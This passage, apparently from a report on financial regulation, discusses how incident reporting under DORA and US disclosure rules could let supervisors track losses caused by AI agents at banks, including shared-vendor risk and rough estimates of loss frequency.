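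| American securities rules for listed companies | Public disclosure of material cyber incidents | Losses too small to matter to investors |

DORA looks the most useful for banks, because a supervisor could use its registers of ICT contracts to find banks that share an agent vendor and then compare their incident reports. *Risk Live*, Risk.net's conference coverage, mentions calls for regulators to use DORA reporting to track systemic risk.

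Supervisors would learn more if the forms recorded whether an agent took part, which vendor and model version it used, whose credential it had, and how much money the institution lost and recovered. Reports of near misses would also help, since near misses are more common than losses. Institutions that cannot tell an agent's actions from a person's would still have to leave these fields blank or guess, so they need better logs first.

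With such reports from 1,000 banks, a supervisor could soon estimate how often independent losses occur. If ten banks reported a loss in one year, the yearly chance for each bank would probably lie between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The reports would help much less with estimating the risk that a vendor shared by all the banks fails, because in the example that would cause losses in only one year out of 100. For that risk, supervisors and insurers would need the contract registers, confidential information about the vendor's architecture, and scenarios.
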